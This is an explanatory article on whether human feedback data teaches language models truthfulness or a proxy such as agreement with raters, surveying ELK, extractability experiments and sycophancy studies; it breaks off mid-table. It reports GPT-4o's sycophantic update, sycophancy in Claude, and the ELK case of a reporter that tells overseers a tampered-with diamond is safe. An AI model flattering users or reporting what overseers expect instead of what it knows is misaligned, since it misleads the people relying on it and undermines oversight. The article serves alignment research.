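# Forecasting whether feedback data will teach a model the intended concept or a correlated proxy

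## What might feedback data teach instead of truthfulness?

Developers of AI chatbots collect human feedback by having people judge their language models' answers, then train the models to give more answers like the ones people approved. Developers often want this feedback to teach a general concept, such as truthfulness, but the judgments usually fit other concepts too. When raters approve true answers on subjects they know well, they are also approving answers they already believe, so a model could learn to give true answers or to give answers that raters believe. Researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have begun to ask whether they can use measurements taken before training to forecast which pattern a model will learn.

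### How ratings reach a model

Training starts with pre-training, in which developers have a neural network predict the next word across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The resulting model contains a lot of information about the world but does not reliably answer questions. When Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the pre-trained model Llama 3.1 405B the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar.

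Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, targeted dataset. The recipe that Lambert treats as canonical comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how researchers at OpenAI built InstructGPT from the pre-trained model GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with such answers.

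Next came comparisons. The contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt from best to worst, and the researchers used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a numerical score. In the standard version, if r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the reward model puts the probability that a rater prefers A at

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

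Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include the raters' reasons, so two scoring rules that rank every pair in the data the same way and by the same margin fit equally well, even if one tracks truth and the other tracks tone.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers further prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues described its target as "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their own labelers and researchers.

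RLHF is now one of several training stages. Another is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. A program can check answers to many mathematics problems but to few questions about health, law or history, so training for truthfulness on those subjects still depends on someone's judgment.

### Six ratings that fit four concepts

Suppose a developer wants to teach truthfulness and collects ratings for the first six answers in the invented table below. The last four columns show how each answer would be judged under four concepts. The seventh answer is not in the training data.

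| Question | Answer | Rating | True? | Rater agrees? | Most people believe it? | Sounds confident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | "Paris." | Good | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How many legs does a spider have? | "Six, I think, but I may be wrong." | Bad | No | No | No | No |
| Who wrote *Hamlet*? | "William Shakespeare." | Good | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which is larger, the Sun or the Moon? | "Possibly the Moon?" | Bad | No | No | No | No |
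| How many minutes are there in an hour? | "Sixty." | Good | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| In which country is Tokyo? | "China, maybe?" | Bad | No | No | No | No |
| Do people use only a tenth of their brains? | "Probably not. I think they use all of it." | None | Yes | No | No | No |

Truth is the intended concept here, the one the developer wants the ratings to teach. The other three are proxies: different concepts that give the same answer as the intended one on most or all of the training data. The brain question is a separating example, one on which the intended concept and a proxy give different answers. (The table assumes a rater who shares the popular belief in the one-tenth figure.)

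A model that has learned any of the four concepts will match all six ratings, so 100% training accuracy doesn't show which concept it learned. Neither six thousand more ratings of the same kind nor a conventional test on fresh examples from the same source would settle the question. If separating examples make up a share d of the test, a model that learned the truth and a model that learned the proxy can differ in accuracy by at most d. With one separating example in a hundred, the gap is at most one percentage point, which noise in real ratings can easily hide. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to text, reports significant disagreement even among labelers who understood the task in similar ways. It also warns that asking the same pool of people to judge the finished model shows only that training fitted their ratings, not whether the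 ratings captured what the researchers cared about.

The seventh row separates truth from the three proxies, but it cannot show which proxy a model has learned, because one yes-or-no verdict divides the four candidates into only two groups. Telling all four apart takes at least two examples, such as a hesitant true answer that an expert rater accepts and the public rejects, and a confident true answer that both reject.

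Adding the brain question to the training data would favour the proxies instead of fixing the problem, because the rater in the table would mark the true answer "Bad".

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is an existing collection of separating examples, with 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. The best model of the time was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if models pick up popular falsehoods from human text. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to these questions about twice as often as GPT-3, so training on feedback can move a model away from popular error. But because people score 94%, a model that had learned only to predict what a careful person would answer could score about as well as one that had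 learned to tell the truth, so a high score would not show which of the two a model had learned.

Proxies also cause trouble in products. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes part of the change to a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's offline tests had generally looked good and early users liked the update, but no pre-launch test specifically tracked sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Sycophancy persists in milder form. In 2026 Anthropic found it in 9% of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison.

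### Reporting what the model knows, or predicting what people will conclude

Agreement with the rater is a harder proxy to remove than a confident tone, because the rater supplies the labels. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explored this problem with an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan of action and forecasts what the security camera will show. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and a few might end with the diamond gone and the camera rigged to show it in place. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense contain the information that somebody tampered with the camera. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to use the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such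 as whether the diamond is still in the room.

The reporter's training data includes only cases that people understand well enough to label, and two different reporters fit those labels. The first, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, translates the predictor's representation of events into terms people understand. The second, the human simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. In the training cases, a person watching the video reaches the right conclusion, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. If the diamond is gone but the video misleadingly shows it in place, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

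If the people who label the data make even occasional mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better than a truthful reporter does, because it reproduces the mistakes. Better labels only partly solve this problem. Christiano and colleagues consider having the person who planned the tampering supply the answers. Those answers would expose a reporter that simulates a naive onlooker, but a reporter that simulates a better-informed onlooker would still fit every label.

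Christiano and colleagues write that it is not obvious which of the two training would produce, and they give considerations on each side. Direct translation might be simpler, because it needs only a mapping from the predictor's variables to human concepts, whereas the simulator needs a full model of human reasoning. But the mapping grows as the predictor's picture of the world becomes larger and less like ours, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Christiano's earlier post *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* adds that a system which already has to predict people can reuse its model of them to answer questions. This point is fairly strong for language models, which are pre-trained to predict what people write.

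These arguments establish that the bad outcome is possible, but they don't estimate how often it happens, because Christiano and colleagues reason about the worst case and reject a training strategy as soon as they find one plausible way for it to fail. Scott Alexander writes in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* that when the labels contain no errors, the AI will make the choice "for inscrutable AI reasons, or just flip a coin". Forecasting the choice is worth attempting only if we can at least partly understand the reasons for it.

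### Truthfulness and honesty

The direct translator reports what the predictor has worked out, and the predictor can be wrong. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, keep the two properties apart with three definitions, each of which covers every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

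An honest and undeluded system is truthful, since it believes whatever it states and whatever it believes is true. Honesty alone doesn't guarantee truthfulness. Evans and colleagues point out that if training rewards both honesty and stating some useful falsehood, a system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. A system that has no beliefs and makes no statements trivially meets all three definitions, so developers also have to ask for informative answers.

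Researchers can test a system's truthfulness by comparing its statements with the facts. To test its honesty, they first have to find out what it believes, and Evans and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this for an arbitrary system. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) offers a workable substitute. Researchers record what a model states under pressure to deceive, then ask about the same matter neutrally. If the neutral answer is consistent, they treat it as the model's belief. They count the model as honest if its statement matches that belief, and as accurate if the belief matches the facts. This method can catch a model that changes its answer under pressure, but a human simulator could pass by giving the popular answer both times.

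"True" and "what the model believes" also agree wherever the model is well informed. Developers who train on ratings usually target truthfulness because people can label whether a statement is true, at least on questions they can settle.

### The forecasting question

The question for a forecaster is this: *given a pre-trained model, a dataset and a list of candidate concepts, say before training which concept will govern the trained model's behaviour on separating examples.*

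Researchers can measure which concept governs a model's behaviour after training by presenting examples where the concepts predict different behaviour and counting how often the model matches each one. The result may be mixed. For example, the model may give true answers to medical questions but agree with the rater on political ones. A forecast can fail because the model learned something that nobody had listed as a candidate.

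A forecast should consider the pre-trained model as well as the dataset, because the same ambiguous examples can teach different models different things. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) describes fine-tuning language models on sentences whose labels fitted a grammatical rule and a superficial cue equally well. Models can learn to prefer the grammatical rule during pre-training, but only if they are trained on a lot of text.

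Researchers can replace the forecast with a direct test, training the model and checking its answers, only where they have an answer key, and they lack one for the questions of most concern. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, another post by Christiano, proposes a way to study such cases indirectly. Researchers would train a model to answer English questions about the grammar and word meanings of French sentences, give it no correct answers about tone, and then have bilingual speakers judge what it says about tone. The experimenters could then check answers for which the training process had no key. Christiano guessed that the plain version would fail, and that it would be more likely to work if training also rewarded plausible answers about tone. This is the right kind of forecast, though it rests on intuition.

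Two quantities could make such forecasts more reliable. Extractability is how little data and effort a classifier needs to detect a concept, starting from a given pre-trained model. Evidence is how strongly the training labels favour one concept over another. Researchers measure it by the share of examples on which the two concepts disagree and by how those examples are labelled.

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a case that shows why evidence in the training data may not be enough to teach the intended concept. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned the language model BERT to classify whether one sentence follows from another. BERT classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words. In its training data, 90% of the pairs with such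 overlap were labeled "entailment". The other 10% were correctly labeled separating examples, but they were not enough to prevent the error. BERT's internal representations did contain the relevant information, since classifiers could use them to recover who did what to whom with more than 90% accuracy.

A model may learn a proxy instead of truthfulness because the proxy is easier to use. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that networks sometimes favour an easy feature over a harder one that predicts the label better, and suggests that examining a network before training could be a low-effort way to predict which features it will use. Lovering and colleagues hypothesised that the more extractable the intended concept is relative to the proxy, the less evidence a model needs to adopt it. The six ratings about Paris, spiders and Tokyo include no examples that separate the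 two, and so no evidence either way, which means a forecast would have to rest on extractability alone. A confident tone shows on the surface of an answer, so a classifier may well find it sooner than truth.

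## Has ease of extraction predicted which feature a model learns?

Ease of extraction has predicted fairly well which of two competing features a small language model learns on artificial tasks. Researchers in this area use "feature" for any yes-or-no property of a text, so truth and agreement with the rater would both count. Most measure ease of extraction by description length, the number of bits needed to send a set of labels using a classifier that learns from the labels already sent.

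### Measuring description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, explain the method with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the same texts, but only Alice has the labels, which record whether each text has some feature. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. They agree beforehand on a type of classifier, its random starting values and its training procedure, so that if they train on the same data they get the same classifier. They then use a procedure called online coding:

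1. Alice sends a first block of labels without help from a classifier. With two possible labels, each costs 1 bit.
2. Alice and Bob each train the classifier on that block.
3. Alice encodes the next block using the classifier's predictions. If the classifier gave the correct label a probability of p, that label costs −log₂ p bits: 1 bit at 50%, about 0.15 bits at 90%, and 6.6 bits at 1%.
4. They retrain on all the labels sent so far, and Alice encodes the next block with the improved classifier. They repeat this until Bob has every label.

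In practice nobody sends anything. Researchers train a classifier on larger and larger portions of a dataset, test each version on the next portion, and add up the costs:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1.

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and S is the number of blocks. The term pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁) is the joint probability that a classifier trained on the first i blocks assigns to the correct labels in the next block, given that block's texts.

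In the invented example below, Alice sends 800 labels in four blocks, once for an intended feature and once for a proxy.

| Block | Labels | Intended feature, bits per label | Intended feature, total bits | Proxy, bits per label | Proxy, total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.9 | 90 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.7 | 140 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.4 | 160 | 0.05 | 20 |
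| All | 800 | | 490 | | 180 |

Relative extractability is the proxy's description length divided by the intended feature's, so here it is 180 / 490, or about 0.37. A value below 1 means the proxy is easier to extract.

Unlike final accuracy, description length reflects how quickly a classifier learns. Voita and Titov showed this with ELMo, an early language model. They trained classifiers on ELMo's activations, the numbers a network computes while processing text, to predict either each word's part of speech or a tag they had assigned to the word at random. At ELMo's lowest layer, the classifier was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), because it could memorise which tag went with which word. But the description length was 302,000 bits for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones.

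### The original test

Lovering and colleagues used this measure to test their hypothesis that a model needs less evidence when relative extractability is higher. They sorted examples into four kinds, which the table below illustrates with ratings of answers.

| Kind of example | Intended feature present? | Proxy present? | Correct label | If the features are truth and the rater's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
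| Both | Yes | Yes | Good | A true answer the rater believes |
| Neither | No | No | Bad | A false answer the rater disbelieves |
| Proxy-only | No | Yes | Bad | A false answer the rater believes |
| Intended-only | Yes | No | Good | A true answer the rater disbelieves |

The training data started as an even mixture of "both" and "neither" examples, on which the two features agree. The researchers then replaced between 0% and 50% of it with proxy-only examples, and never included intended-only examples. The proxy-only examples were always labeled correctly, so they were evidence against the proxy. Ordinary feedback may not supply such evidence, because a rater who believes a false answer would label it "Good".

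The first test used sequences of ten numbers and a small network with no pre-training. The proxy was whether the number 2 appeared in the sequence. When the intended feature was equally simple, whether the number 1 appeared, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contained the proxy without the intended feature. Another intended feature, whether the first and last numbers matched, had a description length more than a thousand times the proxy's. The network then kept relying on the proxy even when a large share of the training data contradicted it.

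In their main experiments, Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned models to judge whether English sentences were grammatical. They used templates to generate 20 datasets, each with 2,000 training examples. The datasets covered three rules: agreement between subject and verb, the use of words such as "ever" and "any" that normally need a negative context, and sentences with a missing object, such as "I know what you recognized". They paired each rule with superficial proxies, such as the sentence's length, its tense or the presence of certain words. In one dataset, the intended feature was that the verb agreed with its subject, and the proxy was that the noun just before the verb was singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" breaks the agreement and leaves only the proxy.

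For each dataset, the researchers found the smallest share of proxy-only examples at which the fine-tuned model had a nearly perfect F-score (a combined measure of false positives and false negatives), above 0.99. They then used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, to measure how closely the 20 datasets' ranking by this share agreed with their ranking by relative extractability. The hypothesis predicts a negative correlation. Lovering and colleagues separately report correlations between relative extractability and the model's average test score, which the hypothesis predicts will be positive.

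| Model | Correlation with evidence needed | Correlation with average test score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| T5 | −0.67 | 0.57 |
| GloVe-based network | −0.58 | 0.14 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | 0.73 |

The first three models and GPT-2 are pre-trained language models. The GloVe-based network starts only from pre-trained vectors for individual words. It could learn the intended feature in isolation on only 11 of the 20 datasets, which helps explain its erratic results. BERT and T5 could learn every intended feature in isolation, so when they relied on a proxy, it was not because they were unable to learn the intended feature.

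When the intended feature was much easier to extract than the proxy, models learned it even from data with no proxy-only examples. This is the most relevant result for ambiguous feedback, because the models behaved predictably even though the labels fit both features equally well.

The correlations are high, but they are weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be, because the researchers calculated them after training all the models and did not use them to predict the outcome on a new dataset. With 20 datasets built from three grammatical rules, the difference between −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5 could easily be chance. Much of the ratio's success also came from the proxy. In RoBERTa, the proxy's description length alone correlated with the evidence needed almost as strongly (−0.73) as the ratio did, while the intended feature's length alone barely correlated with it (0.14). In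 T5, however, neither length alone did as well as the ratio.

Lovering and colleagues also measured something different than Voita and Titov, who left the language model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its activations. Lovering and colleagues trained the whole model, "without freezing any parameters", each time they calculated a description length. So they measured how fast the model learned each feature separately, and used that to predict what it would learn when both were available. This makes the correlation less surprising, since the measurement consists of small fine-tuning runs. It may also make the measurement more accurate, because fine-tuning can change a model's activations as well as teach the model to use them.

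Measuring description length also requires examples that separate the two features. The researchers measured the proxy's description length by training the model to tell proxy-only examples from "neither" examples, which differ in the proxy but not in the intended feature. For the intended feature, they used proxy-only and "both" examples. With only ambiguous data, the two features would have identical labels and therefore identical description lengths. So a developer who wants to compare truth with the rater's agreement needs some answers on which the two differ, with correct labels for each, perhaps from a subject where experts can check the facts.

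Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that the relationship is causal. Features that are easy to extract may share other properties, such as frequency in the pre-training text, that lead models to use them. They suggest testing this by training a model to make a feature easier to extract, then fine-tuning the model on the main task. Later experiments have manipulated a concept's salience in similar ways.

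### Why a model might prefer the shorter description

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory that connects extractability with evidence. They treat a neural network as if it were looking for the cheapest way to describe its training labels. The cost of a rule has two parts, the bits needed to describe the rule and the extra bits needed to correct its predictions:

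total cost = cost of the rule + N × average correction per example,

where N is the number of training examples. A simple proxy has a low fixed cost but needs more corrections. As N grows, the corrections add up, and eventually a more complicated and more accurate rule becomes cheaper.

Suppose the intended rule predicts every label correctly but takes 300 more bits to describe than the proxy. If 1% of the training examples are proxy-only and the rest are evenly split between "both" and "neither", correcting the proxy's errors adds about 0.07 bits per example, so the intended rule has the shorter total description (rule plus corrections) after about 4,200 examples. If 10% are proxy-only, this takes about 800 examples. If none are, the proxy needs no corrections and its total description stays shorter however much data the developer collects. If the intended rule were the simpler one, its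 total description would be shorter from the start, which matches the datasets on which models learned the intended feature from ambiguous examples alone.

On this theory, the number of separating examples matters as well as their share. Lovering and colleagues kept the size of their grammar datasets fixed, so their results can't show whether doubling the data would have reduced the share a model needed.

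More data can also lead a model away from the intended rule. Marty and colleagues describe cases in which the intended rule is simpler than a rival rule but predicts the training labels slightly less well. A network then learns the intended rule from a moderate amount of data and switches to the rival when given more. Feedback from fallible raters could fit this description, since a human simulator reproduces their mistakes. If truth is the simpler concept, collecting more of the same feedback would eventually favour the simulator.

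Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. The task was to judge whether a digit was smaller or greater than 5, and the images also contained colours and small watermarks correlated with the answer. They controlled how reliable each cue was and how hard the watermarks were to learn, and estimated the complexity of each rule by online coding. As the amount of data grew, the networks switched cues in the order the theory predicted. The experiment did not involve language models, and a complicated concept may be easy for a pre-trained model to use because the model has already learned it.

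### The test with reinforcement learning

Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned their models on labelled examples, and the result might not carry over to reinforcement learning. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test with GPT-2. They added short prefixes to the openings of film reviews, and each prefix carried an intended feature, a proxy, both or neither. GPT-2 then continued the review. It earned a high reward for positive text when the intended feature was present and for negative text when that feature was absent. A sentiment classifier served as the reward model.

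The table below lists their six main tasks, starting with the task whose intended feature was hardest to extract relative to the proxy. The last column shows the share of proxy-only training examples that GPT-2 needed to earn high rewards on proxy-only test prompts.

| Intended feature | Proxy | Relative extractability | Proxy-only share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Starts with a hyphen | 0.19 | 50% |
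| High rating out of ten | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Starts with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign, placed after any hash sign | Hash sign | 1.33 | None |
| Dollar sign, placed before any hash sign | Hash sign | 1.58 | None |
| Starts with a hyphen | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | None |

The ranking matches what the hypothesis predicts. The first and last tasks use the same two features with their roles reversed, and GPT-2 favoured the hyphen in both. When the training data included no proxy-only examples, GPT-2's average reward on separating examples rose with relative extractability. Cruz and colleagues found similar patterns in a larger version of GPT-2 and in a second set of tasks where the reward depended on the text's toxicity. They reused the smaller model's description lengths for the larger one because they lacked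 the hardware to calculate new ones.

Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which GPT-2 failed to earn high rewards on "neither" prompts, reasoning that training had not worked and that a developer would not use such a model. The filter is reasonable because the two features agree on those prompts, so it doesn't directly select for either one. But the results therefore cover only successful runs, and reinforcement learning fails more often than supervised fine-tuning does. Some runs also went wrong in a way the filter would miss. In the task with the hardest intended feature, when proxy-only examples were very common, GPT-2's rewards on "both" prompts fell sharply. It had apparently learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. With half the data proxy-only, three-quarters of the training prompts called for negative text, so always writing it was a fairly good strategy.

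The results on intended-only prompts were mixed. In the task with ratings out of ten, GPT-2 did better on these prompts as the share of proxy-only examples rose, as expected if it had learned the intended feature. In the task where prompts started with a hyphen, it did well from the start. In most of the other tasks, GPT-2 learned from the added examples to stop relying on the proxy, but not to respond to the intended feature when the proxy was absent.

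This can happen because the training data, which included "both", "neither" and proxy-only examples, also perfectly fits a third rule, which is to respond positively only if *both* features are present. Proxy-only examples count against the proxy, but they can't distinguish the intended feature from this combined rule. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to treat the three kinds of training prompt separately, which would have much the same effect. Lovering and colleagues saw a related problem in their number sequences, where networks could learn to detect a difficult intended feature when it appeared with the proxy but not when it appeared alone. Because intended-only sentences were hard to generate, they did not test the grammar models on them, and those models might also have learned the combined rule.

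For truthfulness, the combined rule would be to give answers that are true and that the rater believes. A model that had learned this rule would avoid popular falsehoods, but also true answers that people reject. Developers who correct their raters' mistakes about false answers would still need examples of unpopular true answers, labelled "Good", to exclude this rule.

### Features that are easy to extract but not used

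Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that making a model less biased made the bias easier to find inside it, the opposite of what one might expect if models tend to rely on whatever is easy to extract. They studied BERT's error with sentence pairs that share words, and similar shortcuts, such as treating a negative word as a sign of contradiction. Several training methods reduce this kind of error by first training a weak model that picks up the shortcut, then giving less weight to examples that the weak model gets right.

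After training, Mendelson and Belinkov measured how easily a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, could detect the shortcut. They report compression, which is the cost of sending the labels without a classifier divided by the description length. In the 800-label example above, it would be 1.6 for the intended feature and 4.4 for the proxy, so a higher figure means that a feature is easier to extract. These are their results for shared words in BERT models trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs:

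| Model | Compression of the shortcut | Accuracy where the shortcut gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained BERT | 1.9 | Not applicable |
| BERT after ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 39% |
| BERT after one of the best debiasing methods | 4.9 | 74% |

The debiased model relied on the shortcut less, yet the shortcut was easier to extract from it. Across seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, the methods that most improved accuracy on such examples generally left the shortcut most extractable, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.76 in six cases and −0.26 in the seventh. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, so each is imprecise. But when the researchers strengthened one debiasing method step by step, the shortcut became steadily more extractable. This may be because a model has to detect when two sentences share their words before it can handle those cases differently.

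This shows that finding a proxy in a trained model's activations is not good evidence that the model relies on it. It doesn't refute Lovering and colleagues, who measured extractability before fine-tuning and compared two features. The two fine-tuned models in the table started from the same BERT and learned from the same sentence pairs, yet their accuracy on separating examples differed by 35 percentage points. A forecast based only on the pre-trained model and the dataset would miss that difference. Giving less weight to the examples that the shortcut gets right has much the same effect as adding separating examples, so a forecaster should probably count evidence after any such weighting.

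Studies of gender bias have reached different answers in different tasks. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on ordinary data and on data altered to reduce bias, then measured how easily a classifier could extract gender from the resulting models. In one task, the models had to identify whom a pronoun referred to in sentences that either fitted or defied a stereotype about an occupation. How easily gender could be extracted accounted for 82% of the variation in how much better models did on the stereotypical sentences. It accounted for about as much of the variation in most other measures of bias in that task, but for little in three that tracked whether performance gaps followed the share of women in each occupation.

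In the other task the model predicted people's occupations from their biographies, and the relationship was weak. Extractability accounted for only 5% of the variation in one measure, the total gap between how often models correctly identified women's and men's occupations. Orgad and colleagues traced part of the discrepancy to the final layer, which turns the model's activations into a prediction. When they removed examples to balance the numbers of men and women in each occupation, the correlation between the model's errors and the share of women in each occupation fell from 0.76 to 0.32, but gender remained nearly as extractable as before. When they then retrained only the final layer on the original data, the correlation rose to 0.70, and extractability accounted for 45% of the variation in the total gap. Training on the balanced data had mostly taught the final layer to ignore gender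 without removing it from the activations. In this task, extractability was a better guide to how a model would behave after further training than to how it already behaved.

In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied search systems that turn questions and documents into lists of numbers and match the most similar lists. They trained 25 versions of one such system from different random starting points and analysed 24 of them. The versions from which gender was easiest to extract did no better on standard search tests, but they did better on questions that specify a gender, such as who was the first female prime minister of Finland. When the researchers removed most of the gender information from the numbers, performance on those questions fell by about five points, while performance on questions about people that didn't specify a gender was unaffected.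 The systems had therefore been using gender information to answer the questions that required it.

But the systems also performed differently on questions about women and questions about men, and this gap stayed the same after the researchers removed the gender information. They concluded that the bias came from the documents or the questions. For example, the documents about women may have been less informative. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the information and observed the effect. However, their method removes only information that a linear classifier can read. A forecaster who had seen that gender was easy to extract and that the results were biased would have been wrong to conclude that the first caused the second.

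### Tests on current models

BERT, GPT-2 and the other models in these experiments are tiny and old by 2026 standards. The full test involves two competing features, description lengths measured beforehand and varying amounts of evidence, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated it on a current language model. The closest study, *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026), covers 11 openly available models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers).

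Mehri and Schütze studied which previously learned facts a model can build on when it learns something new. They took 70 relations, such as the one between a place and its continent, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned a model to pair Paris with "crab", and many other places with the words for their continents, without mentioning the continents themselves. The training text presented these pairings as details from an invented novel. They then tested the model on places they had left out. A model that has connected the new words with continents will also pair Munich with "crab", whereas one that has only memorised the list will do no better than chance.

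Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained a linear probe to read the original answer, such as "Europe", from the model's activations. The probe's accuracy strongly predicted how well the new labels would generalize. Within each model, the correlation across relations was between 0.87 and 0.92. It was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after they controlled for how accurately the model could state the original facts, the number of answers and training examples, and how often the places or other subjects appeared in pre-training text. Frequency in pre-training text is one of the more obvious alternative explanations for the earlier correlations.

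Every model learned its training examples perfectly, so training accuracy could not predict which relations would generalize. The model's ability to state the original facts predicted generalization less accurately than the probe did. If the same holds for truth, a model that answers factual questions correctly may still not learn truth as the pattern behind a set of ratings. The probe also helped predict mistakes. When a fine-tuned model gave Munich the label for Asia, Asia was more often among the probe's top answers for Munich than among the answers the original model would have given.

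These results extend part of the earlier finding to much larger models, using a measurement that takes less compute because a linear probe leaves the model unchanged. But the experiment has no proxy. The labels follow one relation, and the experiment tests only whether the model learns it. A test closer to the feedback problem would use labels that fit two relations equally well, such as a place's continent and its climate, and check whether the model follows the one that was easier to read beforehand when the two disagree.

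## How well does real feedback separate truth from its proxies?

Real feedback contains some examples that separate truth from agreement, but raters don't reliably choose the true answer in them. In the experiments with BERT and GPT-2, the researchers chose how many separating examples to include and labelled them all correctly. Developers who collect human feedback control neither the number of these examples nor their labels, so a forecaster has to find out how often raters face a choice between a true answer and an agreeable one, and which they pick.

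Agreeing with the user who asked the question is a different proxy from agreeing with the rater who judges the answer, but the two coincide when users rate their own conversations.

### Choosing between a true answer and an agreeable one

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights to predict the rater's choice. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference (reward) model.

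No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped, so the two effects opposed each other when the user was wrong.

To test that conflict directly, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because each agreeing reply was the one a preference model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, while the corrections explained nothing. When the correction also explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still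 scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Since they were not the users in the prompts, they had no mistake of their own to defend, and may just have been unable to tell which reply was right.

A preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore split comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid. They used three datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on two models' answers to their own prompts; and Community Alignment, in which people from five countries choose among four answers. A language model judged whether each claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. On 99 test items, its verdicts on whether the agreement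 was inappropriate matched those of experts 93% of the time. The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
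| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

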